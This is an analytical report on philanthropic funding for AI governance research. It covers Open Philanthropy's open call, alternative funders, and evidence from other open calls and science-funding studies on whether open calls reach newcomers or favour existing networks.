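In this invented example, three researchers want to work out how a regulator could check whether AI companies report serious incidents. One has run a similar study of aviation, and the other two are new to research. They ask for $150,000 to work part-time for a year and cover one country.

Their idea falls within the call, but their budget is below the $200,000 threshold, so Open Philanthropy would have wanted them to try a smaller funder first. If that funder said no, they could send in an expression of interest, with the aviation study as their track record. In the theory of change, they might give the method a 10% chance of being used by a regulator and explain the basis for that estimate. The full proposal would need to address the obvious danger that companies might stop writing down incidents once they know an inspector will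 read the files.

Now the team asks for $450,000 to work full-time and cover three countries. That is well within the usual range for one year, and still enough for two, at $225,000 a year. In either case, the team can apply to Open Philanthropy immediately. Over three years, the request would come to $150,000 a year, which is again below the threshold.

The larger budget also has to buy more. Suppose it raises the chance that a regulator uses the method from 10% to 20%:

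$150,000 ÷ 0.10 = $1.5 million for each expected success.

$450,000 ÷ 0.20 = $2.25 million for each expected success.

On these numbers, the bigger project is the right size for the funder but a worse use of money than the smaller one. It would need a 30% chance of success to match it. A team that padded its budget to get past $200,000 could apply sooner, but its case on cost-effectiveness would be weaker.

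A funder might still reasonably prefer the larger grant if staff time is scarce. If each investigation takes 40 staff hours (another invented figure), the funder gives out $3,750 per hour with the small grant and $11,250 with the large one. EA Funds, which specializes in small grants, accepts that funders working with established organizations can rarely evaluate smaller requests or reply within weeks.

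### Where small projects could apply

Open Philanthropy gave five examples of other funders: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Founders Pledge, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Longview Philanthropy. By December 2026, some of them no longer accepted unsolicited proposals for governance projects.

The Long-Term Future Fund was perhaps the most natural place to send a very small proposal. From 2017 it made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. Its managers decided in 2026 to step back, partly because they had other work they considered more valuable. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that they closed the fund instead of handing over its name because they thought its record reflected the judgment of particular people.

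EA Funds opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, on the same day. EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) dates the announcement to August 11. The new fund supports technical AI safety and AI governance. It aims to accept applications at all times, from individuals as well as new and existing organizations. Its grants are typically below $150,000, and it expects to make few above $300,000. Those sizes cover most of the range Open Philanthropy wanted to leave to others. However, the fund started with only about $1 million, which would pay for six grants of $150,000, and it was trying to raise much more. It has promised quick replies but has not committed to a number of days.

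The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, in rounds that take six to eight months. The deadline for its main 2026 round was April 22. Organizations can still apply for a "speculation grant", which trusted individuals approve both during and between rounds, and the same form may put them in the next round. Most organizations get the money within a month of approval, but there is no deadline for the decision. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) says the chances are generally best during a round. Independent researchers need a sponsoring charity before they apply.

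The AI Risk Mitigation Fund offers money through Lightcone Commons, a platform that started in 2026 and lets several donors consider the same applications and split the cost of grants they all like. Individuals, companies and charities can apply. The fund planned to put about $2 million into the first round, and Dustin Moskovitz about $5 million, so the platform gives applicants another way to reach one of the donors behind Good Ventures, with different evaluators. Applications are open continuously, and rounds are supposed to take place every three months. Applicants who missed the first deadline, August 23, were to get an answer by about January 23, 2027. Each round closes two months before its results, so somebody who applied in December would probably wait until April.

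The other two funders mostly choose their own grantees. Founders Pledge invites expressions of interest only for education and job-related training in low- and middle-income countries, according to its *Requests for funding*. It also funds AI governance, but its *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* describes staff looking for projects that should exist and then finding a team to carry them out. Longview normally begins with suggestions from its own researchers and its network of experts. Its Emerging Challenges Fund, which had given more than $3.5 million since 2022, was closing because, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, a public fund takes sustained attention and Longview is better suited to advising major donors.

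Longview Philanthropy held an open call in 2026 on the danger that AI will let a small group gain lasting control over everyone else. Its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* uses five of Open Philanthropy's six criteria almost unchanged, including reasoning transparency and scope sensitivity. Longview expected first grants to be $100,000 to $2 million a year. The invented team could have applied with its smaller budget if it had tied incident reporting to the concentration of power. The call closed on July 2.

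At the end of 2026 that team would have more funders to choose from with the smaller budget. For $150,000 it could apply to the Transformative AI Fund, Lightcone Commons or, if a charity sponsored it, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Transformative AI Fund usually gives less than $450,000, and the governance call, which was designed for projects of that size, is closed.

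## The case that open calls bring in new people

A funder that finds its own grantees can choose only among people its staff have heard of. It has no good way to tell how many worthwhile projects it is missing. An open call lets the people behind those projects apply.

An open call helps more when the staff know of fewer of the good projects in a field. Suppose 50 projects deserve funding and the staff know of 30. If a call reaches half of the other 20, the funder can choose among 40 good projects instead of 30. If the staff already know of 48, a call that reaches half of the rest adds only one, and the staff may have to read hundreds of applications to find it.

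The gaps were probably large in AI governance. The subject runs from chip design to liability law, and many people with useful skills, such as historians of weapons inspections, may never have thought of themselves as working on AI risk. Muehlhauser had already attributed the swings in his team's spending partly to which opportunities it happened to discover.

A call also makes it easier to approach a funder for the first time. A stranger with a governance project could now fill in the one-hour form instead of writing uninvited, and Open Philanthropy planned to answer every application. A scholar who sees a 5% chance of a grant may well spend an hour applying, but probably wouldn't spend the weeks it can take to find someone to introduce them.

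Publishing the topics and criteria helps people who never hear from the funder's staff what the funder wants. It also lets critics respond before the money goes out, as Søren did with the evaluations call. On the governance call's page, Open Philanthropy invited comments about the program through a form that people could fill in anonymously.

Finally, applicants may propose ideas that the staff haven't thought of. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that no short list of examples could cover all the research it might support, and linked to a longer list of valuable work that applicants could extend or challenge. But it expected less success from proposals outside its main types, so the most surprising ideas may have been the least likely to be funded.

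### What the governance call promised

Open Philanthropy accepted applications from anyone in any country, including people who disagreed with its staff, and particularly encouraged women and people of color to apply. Sometime after August 2025, it added that it was nonpartisan and welcomed proposals "from across the political spectrum".

These commitments concern who may apply and don't determine who gets funded. For research projects, Open Philanthropy generally preferred applicants who worked with an established institution, such as a think tank or an academic laboratory, though it was willing to fund independent researchers. Applicants new to Open Philanthropy could meet that preference easily enough if they held a university post, but those with no institution would have found it harder.

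Open Philanthropy advised past grantees to contact the staff member who had handled their most recent request. That person might send them to the form or to a different process, so the form mattered most to people without such a contact. Applicants were probably newer to the funder than AI governance organizations in general, although this is an inference from the instructions.

By October 2024, three months after the call opened, Open Philanthropy was "thrilled by how many strong applications" it had received, and there were more than its staff could handle. Demand was high, but the strong applications could have come from well-known think tanks as easily as from unknown groups. A proper test would count the winners who were new to the funder and estimate how many of them the staff would have found anyway. Other open calls give some idea of the answer.

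### A call in a field the staff already knew

The closest test of the argument from limited staff knowledge comes from the same funder's work in another field. Since 2022 it has supported "effective giving" organizations, which raise money for charities they consider highly cost-effective. In 2025 it held its first open call for them. Coefficient Giving later reported that it had received about 40 applications, recommended 11 grants and funded 10 organizations.

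Coefficient Giving said the call had turned up new organizations it "wouldn't otherwise have seen". This is good evidence that specialist staff can miss organizations, because the team had been making grants in the field for about three years. However, Coefficient Giving did not say how many there were or whether any were among the ten winners.

The open call's winners reported moving about $14 million to charities in 2025. Coefficient Giving, the funder, estimated their average return at about five to one, after adjusting for the quality of those charities and for donations that people would have made anyway. It estimated five or six to one for all its effective giving grantees, which together moved about $300 million. The winners were nearly as cost-effective as the whole group, but they accounted for less than 5% of the money moved.

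Coefficient Giving also found it useful to compare applicants side by side and see the field more systematically, and the call attracted money from other donors. Such comparisons can be useful even without newcomers, but applications have to arrive together. Staff on the governance call read forms as they came in over 18 months, so they had less opportunity to compare applicants as a group.

In 2026 Coefficient Giving repeated its effective giving call, with a deadline of June 26, and said it wanted to find organizations it was not yet supporting. Existing grantees with renewable grants could ask only for a one-time supplement, while their regular renewals continued separately. This would let Coefficient Giving count the newcomers fairly easily and publish the number if it chose to.

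Coefficient Giving decided against a similar call for incubators, which help people start new charities. There are few credible incubators, and it thought the standard for building a good one was so high that a broad call was unlikely to turn up strong candidates. AI governance has many more potential applicants, since a single law school might have several.

Effective giving differs most from governance in how easily funders can measure results. An effective giving organization can report within a year how much money it raised, so a funder that backs an unfamiliar applicant soon learns whether the grant worked. Nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a policy paper prevented, so a governance funder learns less from each first grant and has more reason to rely on what it already knows about the applicant.

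### New applicants and new work

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 call was much closer in subject to AI governance. Elon Musk had given the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and it planned to award about $6 million in the first round to individuals, small teams and new research centers. Tegmark (2015), in *AI grant results*, counted about 300 applications for about $100 million in total. The institute invited roughly the strongest quarter of applicants to write full proposals.

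The call eventually funded 37 projects, or about one for every eight applications. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 because it thought the original budget would leave good proposals without money. The winners included computer scientists who wanted AI systems to learn human preferences, and other funded projects covered the economic effects of AI and human control of weapons. Open Philanthropy had hoped for this variety because AI safety was so young that it felt unable to predict which approaches would matter. It wanted experts from different backgrounds to try several. An open call suits a funder that is unsure which topics to support as well as which people.

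Two years later, the results looked more mixed. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) relied heavily on the impressions of Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the call and had since become Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk. Dewey thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Another nine seemed promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the call. Those nine, about a quarter of the total, are the best evidence from the 2015 call that open calls bring in new people.

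Eight grants went to people or organizations in the effective altruism community that Open Philanthropy thought were somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy had also grown more worried about researchers who present their existing work as AI safety. For example, a computer scientist who has spent ten years checking software for errors could add a page about dangerous AI to a proposal and continue the same work. This person would count as a new grantee, even though the grant would add little to research on AI risk.

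The six projects on policy and strategy are the most relevant to governance. Open Philanthropy thought that at least some of them would probably have gone ahead without the call, and it doubted that it would have wanted to fund them directly. This may only mean that the institute's panel had different tastes. Open Philanthropy had not studied any of the projects in depth and had low confidence in its judgments about them.

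The review also suggests that an applicant's success can depend on one reader, even in an open call. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the chief executive of Anthropic, sat on the panel and argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy had the impression that none of the ten would have advanced without Amodei's support.

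Small grants may have put off some of the people the organizers most wanted. The institute told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and several applicants told Open Philanthropy they were thinking of withdrawing. Those applicants stayed in, but some applicants from leading institutions with strong proposals dropped out between rounds, and Open Philanthropy suspected the small budgets were part of the reason. The governance call would have been more attractive to such applicants because most of its first grants were at least $200,000 a year.

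Open Philanthropy did not publish how many winners were new to it. That number would have meant little in 2015, when the organization had only just made AI risk a priority and had hardly any grantees in the field, because almost everyone was new to it. By 2024 it had spent nine years getting to know people in the field, so finding a newcomer would have been more significant.

### A call that kept out current grantees

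The European AI & Society Fund uses money from foundations to support public-interest organizations that work on AI. According to its *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026*, the fund distributed €2.4 million in 2025 and used open calls to find the best work. Ten small grants totaling €400,000 supported work on implementing the European Union's AI Act. The other €2 million went to 15 projects on holding governments and companies accountable for harm that their AI systems cause.

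The European AI & Society Fund's accountability call drew a record 325 proposals requesting €46 million in total, and the fund could support fewer than 5%. The fund's *How ready are social and tech justice organisations* reports that 74% of the proposals came from social justice organizations and 26% from groups that work mainly on technology. The fund said that the open call, unlike an invitation-only process, had given it a strong sense of the field's diversity.

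Some winners look like groups that a search among AI specialists could miss. Friends of the Earth Ireland received €108,000 to work on the growth of data centers. BLAM UK, a charity that promotes Black British culture, received €159,999 to protect Black communities from harm by AI policing tools. Amnesty International, which the funder presumably already knew, also won a grant.

European AI & Society Fund's *15 new grantees to hold governments, employers and tech companies accountable* does not say how many of the 15 winners, or of the 35 organizations involved in their projects, had received the fund's money before. The word "new" in the title is little help, because the rules favored newcomers. Under the fund's *Call for Proposals*, former grantees could apply, but organizations with a grant that ran beyond March 2025 could not. Even if all 15 winners were new to the fund, this rule might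 explain that more than the open invitation does. Open Philanthropy's governance call had no such rule.

The European call also gives reason to doubt that a funder can get the proposals it wants by describing them in public. The fund encouraged different kinds of organizations to apply together, but many of the partnerships were between similar ones. It expected many proposals to challenge the market power of large technology companies, but only 7% did. Only 44% mentioned any legal framework, although the program was meant to make regulation work. Most applicants came from Britain, the Netherlands, Belgium and Germany, where such groups have long been relatively well funded.

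The European AI & Society Fund learned from these disappointments that few groups were ready to take on corporate power, and it planned to look for other ways to strengthen that work. Staff can use an open call to find gaps in a field, even if the call brings in nobody to fill them.

The 325 proposals are little evidence of how many people want to work on catastrophic risks. The fund excluded work on hypothetical future risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks), which covers much of what Open Philanthropy cared about most. Far more organizations already work on policing, migration or labor rights than on these risks. The fund's grants were also smaller. The maximum was €200,000 for a whole project, close to the minimum Open Philanthropy preferred to give for a single year.

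### Two calls that have not yet reported results

Humanity AI is a $500 million, five-year program that ten American foundations started to make AI serve the public. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) dates the program's first awards to May 12, 2026. Twelve organizations shared $8 million. The Ford Foundation's copy of the announcement lists ten grants of $500,000, including grants to the Council on Foreign Relations and the AI Now Institute, and $3 million for a project led by the research institute Data & Society. It describes the recipients as having already shown they can shape the conversation on AI, and mentions no open application process. The foundations set aside another $10 million for an open call.

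Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) opened on September 10 and closed on October 21. Humanity AI (2026) said it was looking for applicants who had not usually seen themselves as having a role in shaping AI. The call offered $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years. The work had to take place in the United States and deal with education, labor or the arts, and the people most affected by AI had to lead it. Individuals could apply through a sponsoring charity. No results appear to be public as of early December, so it is too early to say how many winners are new.

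When Humanity AI names the winners of its open call, readers can compare them with the 12 organizations that the same foundations funded first. If most of the winners were already prominent in AI policy, the case for openness will look weaker. That would still be limited evidence about Open Philanthropy's call, because Humanity AI excluded research-only projects, which Open Philanthropy was eager to fund.

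A smaller funder's call is a closer match. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* invited proposals on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI development safe. The foundation expected to spend about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Like Open Philanthropy, it asked applicants to start with a form that should take less than an hour. Applications closed on October 23, 2026, and Astralis expected to decide within eight weeks, so the last applicants should hear by about December 18.

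## The case that open calls favor existing networks

Anyone could apply to the governance call, but Open Philanthropy's staff chose which proposals to fund, and they knew some applicants much better than others. That familiarity can favor insiders even if the staff treat everyone fairly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 people apply whom the staff have never met, and 100 of them have projects worth funding. Of those 100, 80 write a convincing form. So do 90 of the other 300, because a weak project can look good on a short form. A project with a convincing form therefore has a 47% chance of being worth funding (80 out of 170). If applicants with projects worth funding are twice as likely as the others to have a recommendation from somebody the staff trust, the chance rises to 64% for an equally convincing form that comes with one.

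A funder that investigates every project with at least a 45% chance of being good would investigate both applicants. If it raises the cutoff to 60%, it rejects all the strangers, including the 80 with good projects, and keeps the applicant with the recommendation. Open Philanthropy raised its bar in October 2024. No public figures show how this affected newcomers, but a higher standard generally hurts applicants whom the staff are unsure about.

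References count in this field. Sophie Kim's *What's wrong with grantmaking* (2026) includes questions for judging applicants, such as how strongly former colleagues endorse them. Open Philanthropy also consulted outside advisers on some proposals, and an adviser who knows AI governance well probably knows many of the applicants.

### Wording that may have helped insiders

Open Philanthropy expected applicants to have a better chance if they were familiar with its outlook, and people who had spent years around effective altruism already were. An aviation safety expert might know more about incident reporting than anyone on the staff, but would be used to thinking about accidents that kill hundreds of people. The expert would have to learn why the funder cared about much larger disasters and then explain how the project would help prevent them.

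It seems reasonable for a funder to expect applicants to know something about its field, as a cancer charity does. By publishing the advice, Open Philanthropy also told outsiders something that insiders already knew. Its openness to applicants who disagreed with its staff is less reassuring, because people often see the merits of an argument more easily when they already accept its premises.

Seven of the 11 readings that Open Philanthropy suggested in a footnote came from its own circle. Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, wrote the *Most Important Century* series. People on its staff at the time wrote three more: Ajeya Cotra on how ordinary training methods could lead to an AI takeover, Tom Davidson on takeoff speeds, and Joe Carlsmith on whether AI systems would seek power. Another was the governance team's own list of useful research. Researchers at GovAI, a longtime grantee, led the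 work on *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* and *Frontier AI Regulation*. None of the 11 is mainly an argument that people exaggerate the danger.

In the funder's defense, relatively few people outside this circle had written at length about transformative AI, partly because Open Philanthropy had employed or funded many of those who did. The funder also described the list as incomplete, and the works were free online. But several are very long, and a newcomer would need far more time to read them all than the hour Open Philanthropy suggested for the form. Many insiders had read them years before.

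The preference for research at established institutions is harder to classify as favoring existing networks. A host institution can help plan a project, carry it out and publicize the results, and it can replace a researcher who leaves. This preference would favor a law professor with no ties to the funder over an independent researcher who is well known at effective altruism conferences. However, a newcomer without an institutional post has to find a host, and the think tanks most likely to agree are those that already work on catastrophic risks from AI. Some of those, such as GovAI, were already grantees.

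Researchers without a track record could strengthen a well-defined project by naming expert advisers, who did not have to come from AI governance. For example, someone studying how countries might check compliance with an AI treaty could ask a retired weapons inspector to advise. None of these preferences was a strict requirement, since staff expected successful research projects to have "many, but not necessarily all" of the features they listed.

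Open Philanthropy was more resistant to new organizations with broad aims, because it thought a new group should usually start with a focused mission, become good at it and expand gradually. This is sensible advice for most founders, but it favors existing organizations. An established think tank could ask for general support and spend it on several subjects, while a new group would have to win a grant for one project, show results and then ask for broader support. First grants typically lasted one or two years, so this could take a long time in a field where the funder thought a catastrophe might be less than 15 years away.

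### A separate route for past grantees

Open Philanthropy had a good practical reason to send past grantees to their previous investigator instead of straight to the form. The investigator already knows the organization and its finances, so a new form would often repeat what is in the files.

Past grantees could still describe an idea to staff, find out whether it had a chance and change it before applying. Newcomers, who lacked this access, submitted the form and usually got no explanation if they were rejected.

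The separate route also makes any count of insiders among the applicants unreliable. Suppose 100 groups want money, 60 new to the funder and 40 past grantees. Thirty of the past grantees go through their investigators, and everybody else fills in the form. The funder supports 10% of newcomers and half of past grantees, whichever route they take.

| Invented example | Newcomers | Past grantees | Newcomers' share |
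|---|---|---|---|
| Groups seeking money | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Groups that used the form | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| Winners who used the form | 6 | 5 | 55% |
| All winners | 6 | 20 | 23% |

The same decisions look different depending on which records are used. Most winners appear to be new based on the form alone, but a count of every governance grant from the same period suggests that more than three-quarters went to past grantees.

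Past funding is also a poor measure of who is an insider. A researcher who leaves GovAI to start a project may look like a newcomer even if Open Philanthropy's staff have known them for years. A professor may look like an insider because another department at the same university once received a grant for pandemic work. It would be more accurate to count the applicants whom staff knew before they applied, but only Open Philanthropy could supply that information.

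### A rejected applicant's criticism

In the seven-part series *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), Jason Green-Lowe blamed the people who judge applications. Green-Lowe had a large stake in the matter as executive director of the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for AI safety laws. Open Philanthropy, Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund had all declined to fund it. The first post was partly an appeal for donations, and by the last the center had run out of money and stopped work.

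In the last post, Green-Lowe wrote that there was "essentially zero mainstream grantmaking experience among AI safety grantmakers", based on the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of staff at those three funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. A few people had worked at ordinary nonprofits, but apparently not on choosing grants. Green-Lowe left out people who made grants in other fields. Longview, for example, employed Carl Robichaud, who had spent a decade running nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation. Green-Lowe suggested that Longview's AI team ask Robichaud for help.

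An earlier post counted the equivalent of 19 academic-style researchers at the five funders and five experts in political advocacy. The second figure is a weighted sum. Green-Lowe found one definite expert, counted five borderline cases as half an expert each and ten people with a little political experience as 15% of one:

1 + 5 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.15 = 5.

The weights are a matter of judgment, and the count included unfilled jobs at Longview. But the imbalance is large enough that other reasonable weights would probably not remove it.

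Green-Lowe concluded that most AI safety grantmakers had invented their methods or learned them from each other. Since few of their decisions came with written scores, they could easily favor researchers they liked and understood. The series quotes Open Philanthropy's 2016 admission that it was sometimes "difficult to disentangle the case for a grant from the relationships around it".

Hiring practices partly support this picture. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that it is hard to get a job as a grantmaker without both professional experience and knowledge of AI safety, although other relevant expertise may make up for a weaker safety background. Funders have good reason to want this knowledge, since someone who has never thought about transformative AI may struggle to tell a promising project from a useless one. But selecting for it also means that many of their staff come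 from the same community as many of their applicants.

Green-Lowe wanted funders to hire from mainstream foundations and to publish scoring rules. For five years Green-Lowe had helped run competitions for homelessness funding in about 30 American counties. A housing program could get up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised and up to three for enrolling people in health insurance. Independent judges scored anything harder to measure, and the organizers published the results. Grantmakers could still overrule a score if they explained why in writing.

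When Open Philanthropy turned the center down, it doubted the center's political skills and found its lobbying record too weak for the especially high standard it applied to lobbying groups. Green-Lowe objected that the rejection letter contained no scores or benchmarks and did not discuss strategic judgment, risk or scale, which are among the six published criteria. But the letter was short, so these omissions are weak evidence that the staff ignored those criteria.

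Green-Lowe sent all five funders the posts about them a week before publication. Several corrected mistakes, but in Green-Lowe's view none answered the main criticism. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund had earlier said that no functional fund in the world had formal criteria. This was an exaggeration, as the homelessness competitions show. Another grantmaker worried that groups would chase whatever earned points, for instance by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. Green-Lowe thought funders could deal with this by also scoring the quality of the meetings.

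A commenter named Neel raised a different objection. When every major funder has passed on an organization, Neel argued, there is typically a reason, and funders may keep it private because their sources want to stay anonymous. The organization might have offended people in Washington, for example, or made it harder for other groups to get a hearing. Green-Lowe replied that such an explanation would probably have been enough, but that nobody had offered one. Confidential advice can protect a funder from a bad grant, but it can also let a few well-connected people block an applicant who never learns what they said, and the exchange doesn't settle which happened here.

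The center's own history may show how much connections matter, though not in the way Green-Lowe intended, since it is at least as much about losing an insider as about outsiders failing to get in. One commenter suspected that the center had raised money easily at first because people in AI safety knew and trusted its co-founder, Thomas Larsen, who left in 2024. Green-Lowe agreed that Larsen's departure was the main reason the funders lost interest, and thought they had given it far too much weight. However, a founder's early exit is a reasonable warning sign, and a former employee said the center had also hired too quickly.

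Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, offered some evidence that the funder was not overlooking many good projects. When his team tried to find out what it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent proposals were ready for funding. This evidence comes from technical research, where the staff may have had a better view of the field than in governance. Such a search can also miss the same people the original network missed, unless someone outside the network helps.

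### Do past winners keep winning?

Formal scoring would not necessarily solve the problem. The best evidence comes from a Dutch science program. It scored every proposal and funded those above a fixed cutoff, much as Green-Lowe recommended, but past winners still gained an advantage.

Sociologists call the tendency of early success to bring further success the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. It is hard to measure because past winners may simply be better. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) avoids this problem by comparing applicants who narrowly won an early-career grant of €250,000 with applicants who narrowly missed one. Their scores were so close that luck largely decided who won, so any large difference in what happened to them later was probably a result of winning.

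| What happened later | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Excluding the first grant, applicants who narrowly won received more than twice as much research money over the next eight years as those who narrowly missed, an average difference of about €180,000. There was no similar gap between neighboring applicants ranked a few places further above or below the cutoff, so small differences in ability are unlikely to explain the result.

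People who narrowly missed the first grant were less likely to apply for the next one, though most of them had not left academia or the country. This explains only part of the gap. Among those who did apply, 10 of the 40 near-misses won (25%), compared with 26 of the 59 earlier winners (44%). If the near-misses had applied as often as the winners and kept their 25% success rate, about 15% of them would have won a mid-career grant, still well below the earlier winners' 26%.

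Bol and colleagues found no sign that the first grant led to more publications or citations. Reviewers may have treated the first grant as evidence of quality, or the money may have given winners time to write better proposals.

A much larger study found a weaker effect. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025) examined 109,624 applications to six funders in Canada and Europe. Overall, 26% of applicants who won an early grant received a later one, compared with 15% of those who did not. Among applicants close to the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%, with roughly a 9% chance that the early winners had no real advantage. Most of these programs had no exact cutoff, so the comparison was less precise than the Dutch one. Previous winners applied again more often, but reviewers did not give them higher scores.

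Together, the studies are fairly strong evidence that winning one grant helps people win another, but their findings differ on how much it helps and whether reviewers are responsible. The larger study gives little support to the idea that reviewers simply prefer past winners.

Applying these results to Open Philanthropy takes some care. Like the Dutch reviewers, its staff considered an applicant's record and could take past grants into account. The effect could be stronger in philanthropy, because the same few people may judge an applicant's first request and the next one. But those people also follow the work between grants. Renewing a successful project is a reasonable use of what they have learned, so only part of a past grantee's advantage would be unfair. The studies also followed individual scientists, many early in their careers, while the governance call was open to established organizations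 that might have other funding.

Nobody outside the funder can repeat the Dutch test on the governance call, because Open Philanthropy published no scores that would identify the near-misses.

The finding that unsuccessful applicants become discouraged seems the most likely to carry over. Bol and colleagues suggested that funders tell people how close they came, which costs almost nothing. Doing so could have encouraged governance applicants who fell just short of the higher bar to try again.

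One funder in the larger study, the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, gives temporary "bridge grants" to some highly ranked applicants who narrowly miss funding, so they can improve their proposals. Past winners' advantage was less evident there, and Traag and colleagues thought the bridge grants might be one reason.

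## Who applied and who was funded

Open Philanthropy said it received many strong applications to the governance call, but it does not appear to have published how many people applied, what share of them it funded, or where they lived and worked. More is public about the grantees, because Open Philanthropy named the call in some of its grant descriptions.

### What is public about the applicants

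Open Philanthropy, by then called Coefficient Giving, closed the call in January 2026. It said it was "excited about the applications we've funded thus far" but gave no figures. "Thus far" suggests that staff were still considering some proposals, so a few more might have been funded later.

The funder has published application and award numbers for other programs. Open Philanthropy (2021) reported choosing that year's four AI fellows, all doctoral students in machine learning, from 397 applicants, or about 1%. According to public figures, the 2025 effective giving call drew about 40 applications and led to 11 grants, a success rate of about 28%. Jeremy Klemin, the funder's content editor, wrote in a newsletter that those grants totaled more than $1.5 million.

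These rates are too far apart to give a useful estimate of how many applications the governance call received. If it funded 20 projects (an invented number), the effective giving rate would imply about 73 applications, and the fellowship rate nearly 2,000.

Applications to the governance call are harder to count, because one applicant could send several forms. But staff planned to answer every form, so they presumably have a list of them.

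Even a complete list of winners couldn't show how newcomers fared without a count of how many of them applied. Ten new grantees would be a good result if 30 newcomers had applied, but a poor one if 1,000 had.

### Five grants from the governance call

Good Ventures publishes a short description of each grant it makes on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. In at least five of these descriptions, it attributes the grant to the governance call, a request for proposals for "projects related to the responsible governance of AI". These grants total about $4.5 million.

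More than half of that went to one laboratory. Good Ventures' *Hebrew University of Jerusalem — Governance of AI Lab* (2025) records $2,725,000 for Noam Kolt's group to study AI governance and "legal alignment" (roughly, the use of legal rules and methods to guide how AI systems behave). Good Ventures does not give the length of the grant, but over two years it would come to about $1.4 million a year, well within the range Open Philanthropy preferred for a first grant. The call allowed a university laboratory to apply for general support as an organization, and this grant looks similar because it funds research on two broad subjects rather than a single study.

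The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign received $615,000 over two years for Daniel Kang's research on zero-knowledge proofs. An outside evaluator who sends questions to a company's servers has to trust that the answers come from the model the company plans to release, and not from a more cautious one. Zero-knowledge proofs would let the company prove this while keeping the model secret. It would first publish a digital fingerprint of the model, then send a proof with each answer that the fingerprinted model had produced it. Good Ventures' *University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign — Zero-knowledge Proofs for Secure AI Audits* (2025) dates the award to February 2025. The evaluations call, which also asked for work on such proofs, was still taking applications then, so Kang's project could have fit either call.

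The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, received $240,597 to study the enforcement of export controls on AI chips. The United States restricts sales of the most powerful chips to certain countries, but buyers evade the rules. According to Good Ventures' *Institute for Security and Technology — AI Chip Export Control Initiative* (2025), Philip Reiner and Steve Kelly would investigate why compliance fails and design a better enforcement program involving several government agencies. The grant also paid for workshops. The project is close to compute governance, which is the first example of technical work in the call.

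The fourth grant was $500,000 to Speculative Technologies for a 15-week leadership program in AI safety. Good Ventures attributes it to the governance call, although it resembles a capacity-building grant. This attribution fits the capacity-building team's preference for sending such proposals to other teams' calls.

The fifth went to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, for research on international AI governance.

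| Recipient | Country | Kind of organization | Date | Amount | Subject | Earlier support mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew University of Jerusalem | Israel | University | April 2025 | $2,725,000 | AI governance and law | None |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | United States | University | February 2025 | $615,000 over two years | Proofs for outside tests of AI models | December 2024 |
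| Speculative Technologies | United States | Nonprofit | Probably early 2025 | $500,000 | Leadership training in AI safety | None |
| Carnegie Endowment | United States | Think tank | April 2025 | $443,732 over two years | International governance and frontier companies | March 2022 |
| Institute for Security and Technology | United States | Think tank | March 2025 | $240,597 | Export controls on AI chips | None |

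All five recipients are organizations, none of them companies, and four are American. The research projects are at universities and think tanks, as Open Philanthropy preferred. Each grant totals between $200,000 and $4 million, the usual range for a first grant. The funded work touches at least five of the call's six areas, and only strategic analysis has no obvious example.

### The Carnegie grant

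Carnegie's award was $443,732 over two years, or about $222,000 a year, which is about 11% above the call's $200,000 threshold. Matt Sheehan, who studies China's AI policy, leads the project. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)* (2025) describes the project's subject as the international AI governance "ecosystem" and the companies that build the most capable models, so the project spans two of the call's areas.

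Such a proposal could plausibly do well on the published criteria, because Carnegie is an established institution that can publish the research and put it in front of officials, and Sheehan had a record in the subject. The funder has not published how staff judged the theory of change or the risks. Berger wrote that staff practice making and tracking predictions about the main outcomes of grants they approve, so they may have recorded what they expected from Sheehan's project. Good Ventures' description contains no forecast and no reasons for the grant.

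Open Philanthropy had already supported Carnegie in March 2022. It advised past grantees to contact their previous investigator, but this grant carries the call's tag. Sheehan's team may have used the form anyway, or the investigator may have sent them to it. It's also possible that the 2022 money supported other people at Carnegie and that Sheehan had no previous investigator to contact. Whatever the reason, the tag doesn't establish that an organization was new to Open Philanthropy.

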